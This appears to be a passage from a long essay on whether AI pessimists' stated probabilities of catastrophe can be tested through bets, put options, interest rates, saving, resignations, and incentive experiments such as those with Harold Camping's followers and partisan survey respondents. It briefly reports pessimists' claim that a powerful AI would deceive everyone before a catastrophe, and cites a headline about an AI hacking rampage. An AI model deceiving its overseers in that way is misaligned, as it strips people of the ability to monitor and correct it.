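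Suppose Nora gives a moratorium a 10% chance. She thinks she has a 90% chance of surviving with one and a 50% chance without it, and that money is worth the same to her whenever she is alive. If she and the other bettor settle up later, the most she should pay for a ticket that pays $1 if the moratorium passes is

0.1 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 0.09 / 0.54 ≈ 17 cents

An optimist who also gives the moratorium a 10% chance, but doesn't think it affects his survival, should sell the ticket for anything above 10 cents. At 13 cents, both he and the pessimist gain, even though they agree on how likely the moratorium is. Lermen noticed that a pessimist could also trade with someone who had no view about AI risk. Some enthusiasts for rapid AI development might have another reason to bet against the policy, because they expect there to be far more to buy if nobody slows AI down.

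The advantage depends on what Nora would otherwise do with the money. If she would have saved it, she can still pay up to 17 cents for the ticket today. But if she would have spent it this year, while she is sure to be alive, the ticket is worth only 0.1 × 0.9, or 9 cents. A pessimist who would rather spend now than save should therefore decline these bets.

Even a generous price wouldn't reveal Nora's p(doom). Someone with no fear of AI who thought the moratorium had a 17% chance would pay the same 17 cents. To separate fear from political optimism, an observer would have to know how likely she thinks the moratorium is. Another reader pointed out that such bets would also make market prices less accurate as forecasts of policy, since pessimists would push the price above the real chance.

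Other readers questioned whether money would be worth more if the policy passed. One was thinking of money spent on reducing AI risk, which may do the most good when a decent policy has passed or narrowly failed. If an excellent policy passes, there is less left to do, and if nothing comes close to passing, the money may be no help. Nora would then have to work out whether a moratorium would make her money more or less useful before she knew which way to bet. Lermen replied that he had meant money for personal use. Even that might lose much of its value if the policy worked so well that a safe superintelligence later made most things plentiful.

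The last objection is that the bet gives other people a financial reason to block the policy. At 10 cents a ticket, Nora's $100 buys 1,000 tickets. The sellers lose $900 if the moratorium passes and gain $100 if it fails, so they are $1,000 better off if it fails. Nora has an equal incentive to campaign for it, but she already wanted it to pass, while the sellers may not have cared until she bet with them. A few hundred dollars is unlikely to make anyone lobby, but the incentive could matter if pessimists bet millions and AI companies took the other side.

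## Market positions and life choices as substitutes for a bet

Nora needs an opponent to bet on a moratorium or a milestone, but she can bet against the stock market whenever it is open. The traditional way is to sell short, which means borrowing a share worth $100, selling it, and later buying another to return to the lender. If the price has fallen to $60 by then, she keeps $40. If it has risen to $250, she loses $150, and her potential loss has no limit.

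A put option gives her the right to sell something at a fixed price on a fixed date, and she can lose only what she pays for it. Suppose a share index stands at 100 and she pays $1 for the right to sell it at $70 in a year. If the index has fallen to 40 by then, she can buy at $40 and sell at $70, so the put pays her $30. If the index is above 70, the put is worthless and she has lost $1. Traders call such a put far out of the money, because the index would have to fall a long way before the put paid anything.

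### Cowen's challenge

By October 2024 Cowen was telling people who fear AI to back their view with market positions. Marginal Revolution's *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument* (2024) describes a debate at a conference in Berkeley, where many AI pessimists insisted that the end would come as a complete surprise because a powerful AI would deceive everyone. Cowen answered that if share prices never fall in advance, neither events nor arguments will persuade any more investors. He concluded that these pessimists are predicting that their own ideas will stop spreading, which he took as a sign of a weak argument.

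Cowen lists ten common replies that he considers "first-order wrong" in Marginal Revolution's *Effective Altruists and finance theory* (2024). People told him that they didn't want to gamble, didn't know when the world would end, or would have no use for the money. Nobody had ever told him that they would study finance and look for a workable way to short the market. He thought the writer Aella, who is pessimistic about AI, was in effect short already, but she was the only example he gave.

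Cowen made the challenge more specific in August 2026, in the Marginal Revolution post *Mistakes in financial economics*. He recommends spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on far out-of-the-money puts and keeping the rest of one's money in shares. He argues that most of the bad scenarios include a stage of great worry and catastrophe, when the puts would pay out before everyone died. Someone who turned out to be wrong could think of the cost as a mistaken insurance policy. He believes that few if any of the people worried about AI are doing this, perhaps because "deep down" they sense that it won't be so bad.

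This is a better test than a bet on extinction, since the money would arrive while the pessimist could still use it. But it depends on the market crashing before extinction, and Cowen's argument about persuasion doesn't establish that it would. Investors could come to fear extinction and still keep their shares, because cash and bonds would be just as worthless to them afterwards. Fear of AI got more publicity in September 2026, when Coxon's resignation from Anthropic set off what The Ringer's *The AI Apocalypse Bracket* (2026) calls a tsunami of coverage. Yet the Nasdaq, an index of mostly technology shares, didn't peak until 6 October, according to Kotlikoff's *Ok to Panic Re an AI/Stock Market Crash?* (2026). This is only weak evidence against Cowen, because many investors may have read the warnings without believing them.

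### Pessimists who own AI shares

Cowen was replying to the science writer Tom Chivers, who had said that shorting the market would be either terrible or pointless. Chivers's median expectation is that AI will boost the economy enormously, which would cause short sellers heavy losses. He also sees a smaller but serious chance that AI kills everyone, in which case short sellers couldn't collect.

The journalist Matthew Yglesias reports that people worried about AI safety mostly give him bullish investment advice. They told him to buy shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, which paid off well, and some recommend far out-of-the-money call options on index funds, which pay out only if the market rises rapidly. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, explains that these people believe AI will be transformative and might then cause extinction. The transformation matters more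 to an investor, so the opposite of their view is that AI is a bubble. Yglesias finds it a little embarrassing for them that their position looks so much like optimism.

Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates and puts his p(doom) at 50%, has a similar strategy. In *I Raised an AI Investor's P(Doom) Live On Air* (Shapira, 2026), he predicts that AI will be the best thing that has ever happened to the economy until it stops listening to humans, so he recommends owning shares "until doom".

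A formal model supports the idea that a high p(doom) is no reason to sell. *Do negative potential effects of AI imply shorting the market?* (2025) reproduces part of it from the blog Model Thinking. In the model, an investor divides her money between a safe bond, an AI share and a share in some other business. If she thinks she may not live to enjoy her savings, she should spend more now, but the best way to divide what she still invests doesn't change. However, the model assumes that the average return and riskiness of shares stay constant, which rules out the crash before the catastrophe that Cowen's argument depends on.

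Cowen replies that long positions, which gain when prices rise, are "easy bets". Someone who is completely wrong about AI can buy shares and still earn a normal return for the risk. Rohit Krishnan writes on his blog, Strange Loop Canon, that buying Nvidia is a bet that AI will become big and influential, but not that it will become deadly. Both are right about ordinary shares, but Cowen's reply doesn't work for the call options Yglesias mentions, since their buyers lose everything they paid if the market rises only slowly. Buying them is a costly signal that someone expects a boom, though optimists have the same reason to buy.

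Even the level of share prices can't distinguish sceptics about AI risk from pessimists. Suppose companies pay out all their profits, investors want a return of r, profits grow by g a year, and everyone dies with probability h each year. Shares should sell for roughly 1 / (r + h − g) times yearly profits. A sceptic who wants 8%, expects growth of 3% and sees no danger would pay 20 times profits. A pessimist who also wants 8% but expects growth of 8% and a 5% yearly risk of extinction, or about 40% over a decade, would pay the same. Shapira says his own "doomer" valuation is 20 times expected profits, the same multiple as the S&P 500 at the time.

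A pessimist can still own both shares and puts, as Cowen recommends. If Chivers spent 1% of his savings on puts, he would keep nearly all his gains from a boom. Whether the puts would be worth buying depends on their price and on how the catastrophe unfolds.

### What the puts would have to pay

Let h be the chance of an AI catastrophe in a given year. Let s be the share of such catastrophes that begin with a crash early enough for Nora to spend her winnings, and let M be what the put pays in that crash for each dollar it cost. Counting only payoffs from AI catastrophes, a dollar of puts returns h × s × M dollars on average, so it is worth spending if

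h × s × M > 1

At a yearly risk of 3% and a multiple of 20, the left side is 0.6 even if every catastrophe begins with a crash, so Nora should not buy. At a multiple of 100, she should buy if s is more than a third. The table gives the smallest s that would justify buying at other risks and multiples.

| Yearly risk | Over ten years | M = 20 | M = 50 | M = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | never | never | only if s = 100% |
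| 3% | 26% | never | 67% | 33% |
| 7% | 52% | 71% | 29% | 14% |
| 20% | 89% | 25% | 10% | 5% |

At M = 100, someone with Hubinger's credence of a little over 10% in a decade would only just break even if nearly every catastrophe gave investors that much warning. Cowen's challenge is stronger against Shlegeris, whose 20% credence was for a single year. He should be interested even at M = 20, unless he thinks that fewer than a quarter of these catastrophes would begin with a crash that pays out in time.

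Realistic multiples depend on how far the market falls. The VIX closed at 15.30 on 11 August 2026 (Kass 2026, *Daily Diary*). This index measures how much volatility option prices imply for the S&P 500 over the next month, and 15 is fairly calm. Far out-of-the-money puts cost more than they would at that volatility, because sellers charge extra for crash risk. The table estimates the cost of one-year puts on an index at 100, using the standard Black–Scholes formula with 4% interest and no dividends. The volatilities are assumptions, not market quotes.

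| Right to sell at | Assumed volatility | Cost | M if the index falls 50% | M if it falls 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $70 | 27% | 69¢ | 29 | 58 |
| $50 | 30% | 5¢ | 0 | about 400 |
| $50 | 35% | 16¢ | 0 | about 127 |
| $50 | 40% | 36¢ | 0 | about 56 |

On these estimates, Nora could get a multiple of 100 only in an extraordinary crash. American shares fell by about 57% over 17 months between 2007 and 2009. She needs a fall of perhaps 70% within a year, and she also needs her broker to still pay her and enough time to spend the money. She might do better by selling the put early, since its price would jump as soon as other investors became frightened. Puts on individual AI companies would rise more in a crash confined to AI, but they also cost more. Fortune (2026) reported in June that an index of how differently option traders expect individual shares to move was close to its record high.

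The puts would also pay after a crash that had nothing to do with extinction, or after an AI scare that ended harmlessly. Suppose these crashes return an average of 50 cents for every dollar Nora spends. She then needs only another 50 cents from catastrophes to break even, so at h = 3% and M = 100 she should buy if s is above one in six. If the other crashes alone returned a full dollar, both she and Caplan should buy the puts regardless of their views on AI.

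A purchase of the puts that Cowen recommends to pessimists is hard to interpret, because the buyer might fear only an ordinary crash. In November 2026, after the Nasdaq had fallen 8% from its peak, the Boston University economist Kotlikoff warned of such a crash, saying that AI was about to bring down the S&P 500. A refusal to buy is just as hard to interpret. Nora might refuse because she expects no warning or thinks the puts are too expensive, and her p(doom) would be insincere only if she refused because her credence in a catastrophe was low.

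Nora may also have to keep buying puts for years. At h = 3% and s = one third, she has a 1% chance each year of collecting on an AI catastrophe. If she spends $5,000 a year for ten years, there is a 90% chance that she never collects, in which case she loses $50,000 unless there is an ordinary crash. Krishnan suggests renewing long-dated puts, but he warns that many market positions can be wiped out before other investors come to share the view behind them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who expects very rapid progress in AI, had this kind of problem in July 2026. Shapira (2026), in *Anthropic's AI Went on a Hacking RAMPAGE, Leopold's Fund CRASH*, lists reports that his hedge fund's assets had dropped to $10 billion after heavy losses and that the trading firm Citadel had bought its portfolio of listed investments. Shapira says the fund faced a margin call, a lender's demand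 for more security. A buyer of puts never gets a margin call, but she can still run out of money or give up before the puts pay off.

Krishnan first thought pessimists were wrong to say they couldn't bet, then changed his mind about some of them. Someone who can't tell what will happen or when, and expects no visible warning even the day before the end, has no trade to make. He also complains that nobody could ever prove this belief wrong, which is fair, but people can sincerely hold unreasonable beliefs.

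### Harms that investors can and can't trade on

Nora could instead look for a position that pays when AI does damage, rather than whenever shares fall. Hindustan Times' *You can’t trade your way through the AI apocalypse*, a reprint of an Economist article from September 2026, describes several. One is to buy shares in the security company CrowdStrike. Fear of AI-enabled hacking had helped more than double their price in six months, to nearly 200 times the company's expected yearly profits. A more adventurous investor could bet against the firms most vulnerable to hackers, for example by buying credit-default swaps on regional banks, which are contracts that pay out if a bank fails to repay its debt.

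Trades that would gain from AI-driven hacking and fraud, unlike Nvidia shares, separate people who expect AI to be dangerous from people who only expect it to be profitable. But someone can expect a great deal of hacking and fraud while giving extinction almost no chance.

Insurance would be the obvious choice for larger disasters, but hardly anyone sells it. Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policies for American insurers, released a template in 2026 that excludes many kinds of claim for damage from generative AI. Several big insurers have asked regulators to let them exclude such risks, and the start-ups that hope to take their place are tiny. The Economist argues that coverage is scarce because AI threats are too new for buyers or sellers to estimate their probability. It adds that no insurer would survive extinction to pay a claim.

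Cowen answers part of this by arguing that if markets are bad at pricing unusual long-term risks, that is all the more reason to buy puts. He is right if the sellers have overlooked the risk and charge too little. But when sellers know they can't judge a risk, they tend to charge more or refuse to cover it, as the insurers have.

### What interest rates reveal

Shapira titled one part of his discussion of Cowen's challenge "Interest Rates: Where Cowen Has Me". Interest rates are a harder problem for pessimists than share prices, because a boom and a catastrophe should push rates in the same direction.

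In the article that supported Caplan's view of interest rates, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish use a standard formula called the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate, or the rate after inflation, and g is the growth rate of the economy. σ measures how strongly people want to spend similar amounts from year to year, and ρ measures how much they prefer spending now to spending later, which includes the chance that they will die first. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer soon or expect to die soon, so borrowers have to offer higher interest rates to attract savings.

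With σ at 1, growth of 2% and an ordinary ρ of 1%, the rule gives a real rate of 3%. If everyone put the chance of extinction over the next decade at 10%, the rate would be about one percentage point higher, and at 50% it would be about seven points higher. The real rate on 30-year American government bonds was 1.6% at the end of 2022, and Britain sold a 50-year bond at −2.4% in autumn 2021. Chow and colleagues conclude that investors did not expect transformative AI within 30 to 50 years, and that prices were especially hard to reconcile with its arrival within ten.

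They support the formula with data from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, where higher real rates have tended to precede faster growth over the next ten to 20 years. They warn that the observations overlap and don't prove that expectations of growth caused the higher rates. They found essentially no direct evidence of how extinction risk affects interest rates. The risk of disasters that people survive may even lower rates, because people who fear hard times save more. If people feared both extinction and a long depression, interest rates might not change.

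Low interest rates are decent evidence that few wealthy investors expected the world to end within a few years. They are poor evidence about whether investors saw a 10% risk, because the formula misses the 2022 rate by 1.4 percentage points, which is more than such a risk would add. The rates also date from before ChatGPT had changed many people's minds about AI, so they can't show what investors think now.

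Chow and colleagues describe a market price as roughly an average of investors' beliefs, weighted by wealth, so it also reflects some people's beliefs much more than others'. Suppose people who give extinction a 50% chance within a decade own 1% of all wealth and everyone else thinks the risk is zero. On this rough account, the pessimists raise the interest rate by 0.07 percentage points, too little for anyone to notice. Cowen calls market prices a "testing referendum" on AI pessimists' predictions and says the prices don't support them. That counts against the predictions' accuracy, but someone can sincerely disagree with the market.

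If the market is wrong about AI, Chow and colleagues say, a sincere pessimist could borrow cheaply or bet that real interest rates will rise. They estimate that investors could easily have made $1 trillion from mispriced American government bonds alone. A bet on higher rates would pay as soon as other investors started to worry, without waiting for a crash. But someone who expected AI to bring a safe boom should make the same bet.

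### Saving and borrowing

Nearly all pessimists about AI decide how much to save, including the many who have never bought an option. The psychologist Paul Bloom has written about a computer scientist who told a festival audience that there was a 99% chance of AI wiping out humanity in about ten years. Bloom later asked him whether he was saving for retirement or for his children's education, and the man avoided the questions. Bloom guessed that the man's views had no effect on how he lived.

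Pessimists often reply that people should plan for the futures in which they survive, because a pension matters only in those. The strength of this reply depends on how likely survival is. Suppose Nora has $100,000 to divide between the next ten years and her old age, and her savings earn no interest. She values each doubling of her spending equally, and would split the money evenly if she were sure to survive the decade.

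| Credence in extinction within ten years | Amount she should save |
|---|---|
| 0% | $50,000 |
| 10% | $47,400 |
| 50% | $33,300 |
| 99% | $990 |

Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% should save almost as much as anyone else, so an outsider couldn't distinguish her from someone with no fear of AI. If she puts it at 99%, she should save almost nothing, so Bloom's computer scientist had an inconsistency to explain if he was saving normally.

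Someone who fears AI but carries on as normal might simply be following habit. People do change their plans when their life expectancy changes, but not always by much. Chow and colleagues cite research in Malawi, where a new AIDS treatment lengthened lives and led people to save more and spend more on education. They also cite a study of Huntington's disease, which reduces life expectancy to around 60. People who learned early that they carried the gene were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. But people with a fatal diagnosis reportedly change their spending only moderately, apart from medical bills. Nobody concludes from this that they secretly expect to live, so the same behaviour in someone who fears AI is weak evidence of insincerity.

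Pessimists also have a reputational reason to save. A campaigner who tells a minister that she has emptied her pension may look unstable rather than sincere, which could make it harder to win the policies she may be relying on to survive.

Caplan's suggestion that doomers should borrow massively takes the same test further. But the table above implies only a small change for someone who puts the risk at 10%, and lenders may refuse to finance a large one, as Colbourn found. If she is wrong, she also has to repay the loan and will be poorer in old age.

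Saving less or borrowing to spend is still a better signal of credence than most conduct, because altruism doesn't explain it. Only the spender enjoys the extra spending, and she will have less money later if the world survives. The signal is weak from people who would have spent the money anyway. A commenter on Strange Loop Canon had met people who were proud of not saving because of AGI, but noted that people have always found excuses for not saving. Another thought it made sense to spend early if AI would either kill everyone or make everyone rich, so the behaviour can't show which of these someone expects.

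### Pay cuts and resignations

Career choices can involve much larger sums. The engineer who challenged Burja had left a well-paid job, and Coxon gave up shares in Anthropic by leaving before they vested, meaning before they became his to keep. Some journalists found Coxon's decision hard to believe. The Ringer reports that he resigned on 8 September 2026, after four months at the company and about three years at OpenAI.

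Coxon's resignation is strong evidence against the theory that insiders talk about extinction to make their companies look powerful and valuable. Someone promoting Anthropic for that reason would want to keep his shares. Critics have suggested other motives. Marcus, who rejects Coxon's forecast, describes a thread that portrayed Coxon as a Democratic operative without real evidence. He also calls it absurd to treat Coxon as an entry-level employee, and thinks he was in a position to know what people at the two companies believe. Coxon gained a great deal of attention, which might be worth more than the shares to someone who wanted a public career, but that would have been hard to predict.

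How high Coxon's credence is can't be worked out from what he gave up. Suppose an employee would lose $1 million by resigning, and she thinks her protest would remove one millionth of the risk of extinction. If p is her credence in extinction and V is the value she places on preventing it, she should resign when

p × (1/1,000,000) × V > $1,000,000

If she values each of 8 billion lives at $1 million, V is $8,000 trillion, and she should resign even if p is only a little over 0.01%. If she cares only about her own life and values it at $10 million, she shouldn't resign even if she is certain of extinction. The decision depends far more on how much she cares about other people than on whether she thinks the risk is 5% or 50%.

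Whether an employee resigns also depends on what she thinks resigning would achieve. If she believes she can reduce the risk more from inside, she should stay and collect her shares, as Hubinger has. Someone else might resign because she thinks it wrong to help build anything with even a small chance of killing everyone, whether or not her departure changes the outcome. Taking a large pay cut is therefore a costly signal of someone's values, and of her belief that the danger is likely enough to take seriously. Running down a pension costs far less and earns no admiration, but it depends more directly on how likely someone thinks she is to need the money.

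## Studies that paid people to reveal contested beliefs

Resigning or not saving for a pension is hard to interpret because one person's choice can have many causes. Researchers studying other contested beliefs reduced this problem by making the same offer to whole groups and comparing their answers. They also mostly offered gifts instead of bets. Nobody in the experiments below could lose money, which removes several of Clara's reasons for refusing to bet, such as risk aversion and suspicion of what the other side knows.

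### Harold Camping's followers

Harold Camping ran Family Radio, an American network of Christian stations. He predicted that the Rapture, when God would take true believers up to heaven, would come on 21 May 2011, and that the world would end five months later. Some of his followers left their jobs or spent their savings spreading the warning.

Shortly before the date, four economists tested whether the followers' belief was sincere (Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues, 2016, *The economics of faith*). They offered followers $5 immediately or a larger sum, up to $500, four weeks later, when the date would have passed. The offer resembles a prepaid bet, except that followers who took the $5 didn't have to repay anything. The economists made the same offer to Seventh-day Adventists, who also expect Christ to return but don't say when. The two groups together had only a few dozen people.

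Nearly all of Camping's followers chose the $5 over a later payment, even when the later payment was $500. The Adventists were generally willing to wait for a few dollars more. Distrust of the economists can't easily explain the difference, because the Adventists had the same reason to wonder whether the later payment would arrive.

Suppose a follower would normally want $7 to wait four weeks instead of taking $5 now. If he expects to have no use for money after the Rapture, he should turn down $500 only when

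(1 − p) × $500 < $7

His credence in the Rapture, p, must therefore be above 98.6%. A follower who privately put the chance at 50% would be giving up an even chance of $500 to get $5.

Augenblick and colleagues treat faith as a good that people demand. The idea comes from Blaise Pascal, who argued that believing in God is a good wager because the possible reward is infinite. If people hold a belief partly for its benefits, fewer of them should hold it as it becomes more expensive. Raising the later payment made it more expensive to act on Camping's prophecy, but his followers didn't respond. Augenblick and colleagues conclude that the followers' beliefs were extreme and sincere.

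Some may instead have given up $495 because they felt that signing up for money after 21 May would betray their faith. People do make sacrifices of that size for a church. But this motive would have to explain the choices of nearly everyone in the group, and a believer who felt so strongly about betraying the prophecy probably wasn't just repeating it for effect. Marginal Revolution's *The demand for religious beliefs and the economics of faith* (2016) takes the results as a sign that such groups "really mean it, at least in the experimental context".

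Doomsday cults are therefore a poor comparison for a critic who wants to show that AI pessimists are insincere. They better illustrate how little sincerity has to do with accuracy, since the Rapture predicted for 21 May did not happen.

### The same offer to an AI pessimist

Camping's followers had a date four weeks away and were almost certain of it. Most AI pessimists have neither a date nor near certainty. Suppose Nora gives extinction a 10% chance over the next ten years, spread evenly. Ten years is about 522 weeks, so her credence that it will happen in the next four is

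1 − 0.9^(4/522) ≈ 0.08%

If that were her only reason to prefer money now, she should give up $5 today for anything above $5.004 in four weeks. The table shows the same calculation for other beliefs, assuming money would be worthless after the catastrophe.

| Belief | Chance within four weeks | Payment in four weeks worth $5 now |
|---|---|---|
| 10% within ten years | 0.08% | $5.004 |
| 50% within ten years | 0.5% | $5.03 |
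| 20% within one year | 1.7% | $5.09 |
| 99% within ten years | 3.5% | $5.18 |
| 99% within four weeks | 99% | $500 |

Even Bloom's computer scientist, who gave extinction a 99% chance in about ten years, should ask for only 18 cents extra to wait four weeks. Ordinary impatience would hide such a small amount. If an AI pessimist chose to wait four weeks for $7, she would have shown only that she didn't expect to die within the month.

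The economists could make the wait longer, but it would then be hard to distinguish fear of AI from slightly greater impatience. If Nora discounts later money by 5% a year, $5 now is worth the same to her as $8.14 in ten years when she ignores the risk of extinction, and $9.05 when she allows for it. Someone with no fear of AI who discounts by 6% a year would want $8.95. A comparison group would help only if its members were as patient as the pessimists apart from the fear of AI, and people who worry about AI may differ from their neighbours in age, income and much else.

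### Paying partisans to be accurate

Camping's followers stuck to their choices when their beliefs cost them money, but supporters of American political parties change some of their answers even for a dollar or two.

American unemployment fell from 7.1% to 5.5% between 1980 and 1988, under the Republican president Ronald Reagan. In a 1988 survey, over 80% of strong Republicans said that it had improved, but only about 30% of strong Democrats did. *You Cannot be Serious* (Prior, Sood and Khanna, 2015) gives this as one of many examples of the two parties' supporters disagreeing about plain facts. Political scientists had usually concluded that people see the world through their party loyalties. But some Democrats may have known, or been able to guess, that unemployment had fallen and not wanted to give Reagan credit. Their answers would then be expressive statements, like the football supporter's.

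Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, ran two experiments to test whether incentives for correct answers narrow the gap between the parties on factual questions about politics. In the first, part of a large national survey in 2008, some participants answered for nothing, while others entered a raffle for an Amazon gift card and had a better chance of winning if they got more questions right. The second, in 2012, recruited people through Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people to do small tasks. In a passage that Caplan quotes on Econlib (2013), the researchers report that the incentives reduced the gap by about 55% in one experiment and 60% in the other.

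These averages leave out questions on which unpaid Democrats and Republicans didn't differ, which is reasonable because there was no gap to close. But leaving them out may slightly exaggerate the effect, because some gaps among the unpaid participants will have arisen by chance and would probably have been smaller in a new group.

Prior and colleagues ran experiments with nationally representative samples. In 2004, 618 people answered five questions on topics such as the unemployment rate, the federal debt and the share of Americans without health insurance, and a randomly chosen group earned $1 for each correct answer. In 2008, 1,511 people took part and the payment was $2. The researchers limited each question to about a minute to keep people from looking up the answers.

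The researchers sorted the wrong answers by which party they favoured. George W. Bush, a Republican, was president both times, so Republicans who put unemployment too low and Democrats who put it too high had both made errors in their own party's favour. People who simply don't know the answer should err for and against their own party about equally often, so the difference between the two rates measures partisan bias. The results below leave out independents and people whose questions mentioned Bush by name.

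| Group | Errors favouring own party | Errors favouring the other party | Bias in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both years, unpaid | 39.6% | 28.1% | 11.5 |
| Both years, paid | 34.8% | 28.7% | 6.1 |
| 2008, unpaid | 38.3% | 28.4% | 9.9 |
| 2008, paid $2 | 34.1% | 30.3% | 3.8 |
| 2008, asked to be accurate | 34.9% | 31.6% | 3.4 |

(The last figure differs slightly from the subtraction because of rounding.) Payment removed almost half of the bias over the two years and about 60% in 2008.

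The last group received no money for correct answers. They read an introduction saying that the questions had right and wrong answers, and a sentence in red asking them to answer as accurately as they could because it was "really important". These instructions reduced the bias as much as paying $2 an answer did.

None of these estimates is precise. The payments reduced the bias by 5.4 points over the two years, with a margin of error of about 5 points either way, so the true effect could be close to nothing or close to the whole bias. The estimate for the written appeal is even less certain. The findings are more convincing together, because the four experiments used different questions and different kinds of sample, and all found a substantial reduction.

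Caplan was delighted, and wrote that the size of the effects surprised even him. The results help him against Cowen, who had asked why a tiny bet should reveal what anybody thinks, but the written appeal suggests that money may not be essential. If asking people to take a question seriously works as well as paying them, an interviewer could learn something about a pessimist's credence without proposing a bet, by asking for her honest best estimate and explaining why it matters.

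### Loyalty and guesswork

People may change their answers when paid because they think more carefully, so Marginal Revolution's *Partisan Bias Diminishes When Partisans Pay* (2013) goes too far in taking the first of these results as evidence that people "don't actually believe what they say". Prior and colleagues give the example of a Democrat who doesn't know the unemployment rate. She gives a high figure because she knows that a Republican is president and assumes that things must be bad, not because she is hiding a better estimate. For $2, she might think for longer and notice that this is a poor way to guess.

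Payment for correct answers can't always stop people from guessing in their party's favour. Suppose a Democrat thinks four possible answers to a question are equally likely. If a correct answer earns $1, each is worth 25 cents to him, so he can pick the one that embarrasses the Republicans at no cost. If he can also earn 30 cents by admitting that he doesn't know, the partisan answer costs him 5 cents. Bullock and colleagues added a payment for "don't know" answers in their second experiment, and the gap between the parties shrank by about 80%. They conclude that the apparent gulf in beliefs "may be more illusory than real", and that Americans know little about politics but often recognise that they don't know.

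The equivalent for AI would be a person who says the risk is 20% because that sounds suitably alarmed, but who has no definite estimate. A critic who thinks she secretly believes it is 1% and an ally who thinks she calculated the 20% are equally mistaken.

Among unpaid participants in Prior and colleagues' 2008 study, those who knew more about politics showed more partisan bias. This pattern disappeared with payment or the written appeal. The most knowledgeable participants seem to have had the accurate information but withheld it until they had a reason to use it. If the same is true of AI, an expert's p(doom) could still be influenced by loyalty or alarm.

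Reminding people of their party also seemed to affect their answers. Half of the 2008 participants saw questions that mentioned Bush, which appeared to increase the bias and cut the effect of the incentives by about half, although chance could explain that reduction. People may therefore give a different p(doom) during an argument about AI companies than when the question appears in a dull list of forecasts. Both parties contributed to the partisan gap, and AI optimists can also answer expressively, as when a sceptic says "basically zero" to annoy people who worry about AI risk.

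### Smaller effects, and answers that please the researcher

Later experiments have given mixed results. In one, the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' inflation forecasts shrank by roughly 70% when people were paid for accuracy. Forecasts are closer to the dispute about AI than questions about known facts are, because forecasters can't already know the answer. But the political scientists Erik Peterson and Shanto Iyengar concluded in 2021 that cheering for one's party inflates disagreement about facts only modestly. They paid participants for correct answers and let them search for information first, and the participants still chose sources that suited their party.

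Adam Berinsky, another political scientist, found still less insincerity when he studied rumours. In work published in 2018, he looked at Republicans who said that Barack Obama was a Muslim, and at Democrats who said that people in the federal government knew about the attacks of 11 September 2001 in advance. He tried several ways of discouraging people from endorsing these rumours just to express dislike of the other side, but almost nobody changed their answer. People may exaggerate about unemployment figures, which they don't much care about, and still mean what they say about a conspiracy.

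Some critics doubt that paid answers are more sincere. A participant who wants the money has to give the answer that the researcher will mark as correct, which may not be what he believes. Suppose the official unemployment rate is 5%, but a man is convinced that the government fakes the figure and thinks the true rate is 15%. He says 15% when unpaid and 5% when offered $2 for a correct answer. The researcher records that payment revealed his real belief, when it led him to hide it. The written appeal in Prior and colleagues' 2008 study could have had the same effect, because it began by mentioning government statistics. The problem is more serious with reciprocal scoring.

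The objection is strongest when people distrust the source that decides the answer. It applies less to a forecast whose result both sides would accept, such as whether an AI wins a competition. It also can't explain the Camping result, because the economists let followers choose whichever of two sums of money was worth more to them, and didn't reward anyone for saying that the Rapture would or wouldn't happen.

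### Bets on global warming

Climate scientists have also tried public bets, but in that debate the people warning of danger usually offered them and the doubters usually refused.

In 2004 the magazine Reason reported that Richard Lindzen, a climatologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a prominent sceptic, was willing to bet that the world would be cooler in 20 years. James Annan, a British climate scientist, tried to accept. According to Annan, Lindzen would bet on cooling only at odds of 50 to 1. Lindzen said that the magazine had misquoted him, and gave a different account of the terms. They never made the bet. (He would have lost a bet on cooling, since 2024 was the hottest year on record.)

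If Annan's account is right, Lindzen's terms would have let him break even with only about a 2% chance of cooling, so they didn't show that he expected it. But he was mainly known for arguing that greenhouse gases would cause little warming, not that the planet would cool. Someone who expects a rise of a few tenths of a degree should refuse an even-money bet against any rise, just as Krugman had little reason to bet on a forecast he had never made. A better test would have set the threshold halfway between the warming Lindzen expected and the warming Annan expected.

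In 2005, Annan made an even $10,000 bet with Galina Mashnich and Vladimir Bashkirtsev, two Russian solar physicists who thought that changes in the sun would cool the Earth. Annan would win if the average global temperature was higher in 2012–2017 than in 1998–2003. It was about 0.3°C higher, so the physicists were wrong. They were probably sincere, though, because they had staked a substantial sum on a prediction that few of their colleagues shared.

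AI pessimists who turn down Caplan are not in the same position as the climate sceptics who turned down Annan, so their refusal is not good evidence that they are bluffing or that Caplan is right. Annan offered to bet on measured temperatures, not on whether warming would destroy civilisation, and both sides expected to be alive in 2018 with money still worth having. His bet is comparable to a milestone bet on AI capabilities, and AI pessimists have accepted several of those. Neither kind of bet tests whether someone expects harm, since a person who expected the world to warm and thought this would be pleasant could have taken Annan's side.

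### An experiment on beliefs about AI

No published study appears to have tested whether payment changes what people say about AI risk. The partisan experiments could be adapted fairly easily to test this, if the questions can be settled within a year or so. Researchers could ask pessimists and optimists how likely some milestone is, pay a random half of each group for accuracy using a proper scoring rule, and pay the rest a flat fee.

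Suppose unpaid pessimists give the milestone an average probability of 60% and unpaid optimists give it 40%. If the paid groups give 55% and 45%, the gap is half as large when people are paid for accuracy. If the paid groups also give 60% and 40%, loyalty probably isn't producing the gap. Researchers could make this comparison without working out any individual's credence or persuading anyone to gamble, but they would need a fair number of participants. If individual forecasts typically differ from their group's average by about 25 points, detecting a 10-point change in one group would take around 100 paid and 100 unpaid participants, and detecting a 5-point change would take about 400 of each.

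A third group of participants could receive only a request to be accurate, as in 2008. If the request changed answers as much as payment did, researchers could also use it for questions that nobody can ever score, such as the chance of extinction. This assumes that people who stop exaggerating about next year's AI systems would also stop exaggerating about extinction, which might not be true.

An anonymous survey might also miss the exaggeration that critics care about most, because people who overstate their fears for an audience may answer honestly in private, whether or not they are paid. Researchers could address this by comparing participants' private answers with the figures they have already given in public. If pessimists say 20% in public and 5% in private, the critics are right about them. Coxon claims that senior people at the AI companies tone down their fears for the press, in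 which case their private figures should be higher than their public ones.
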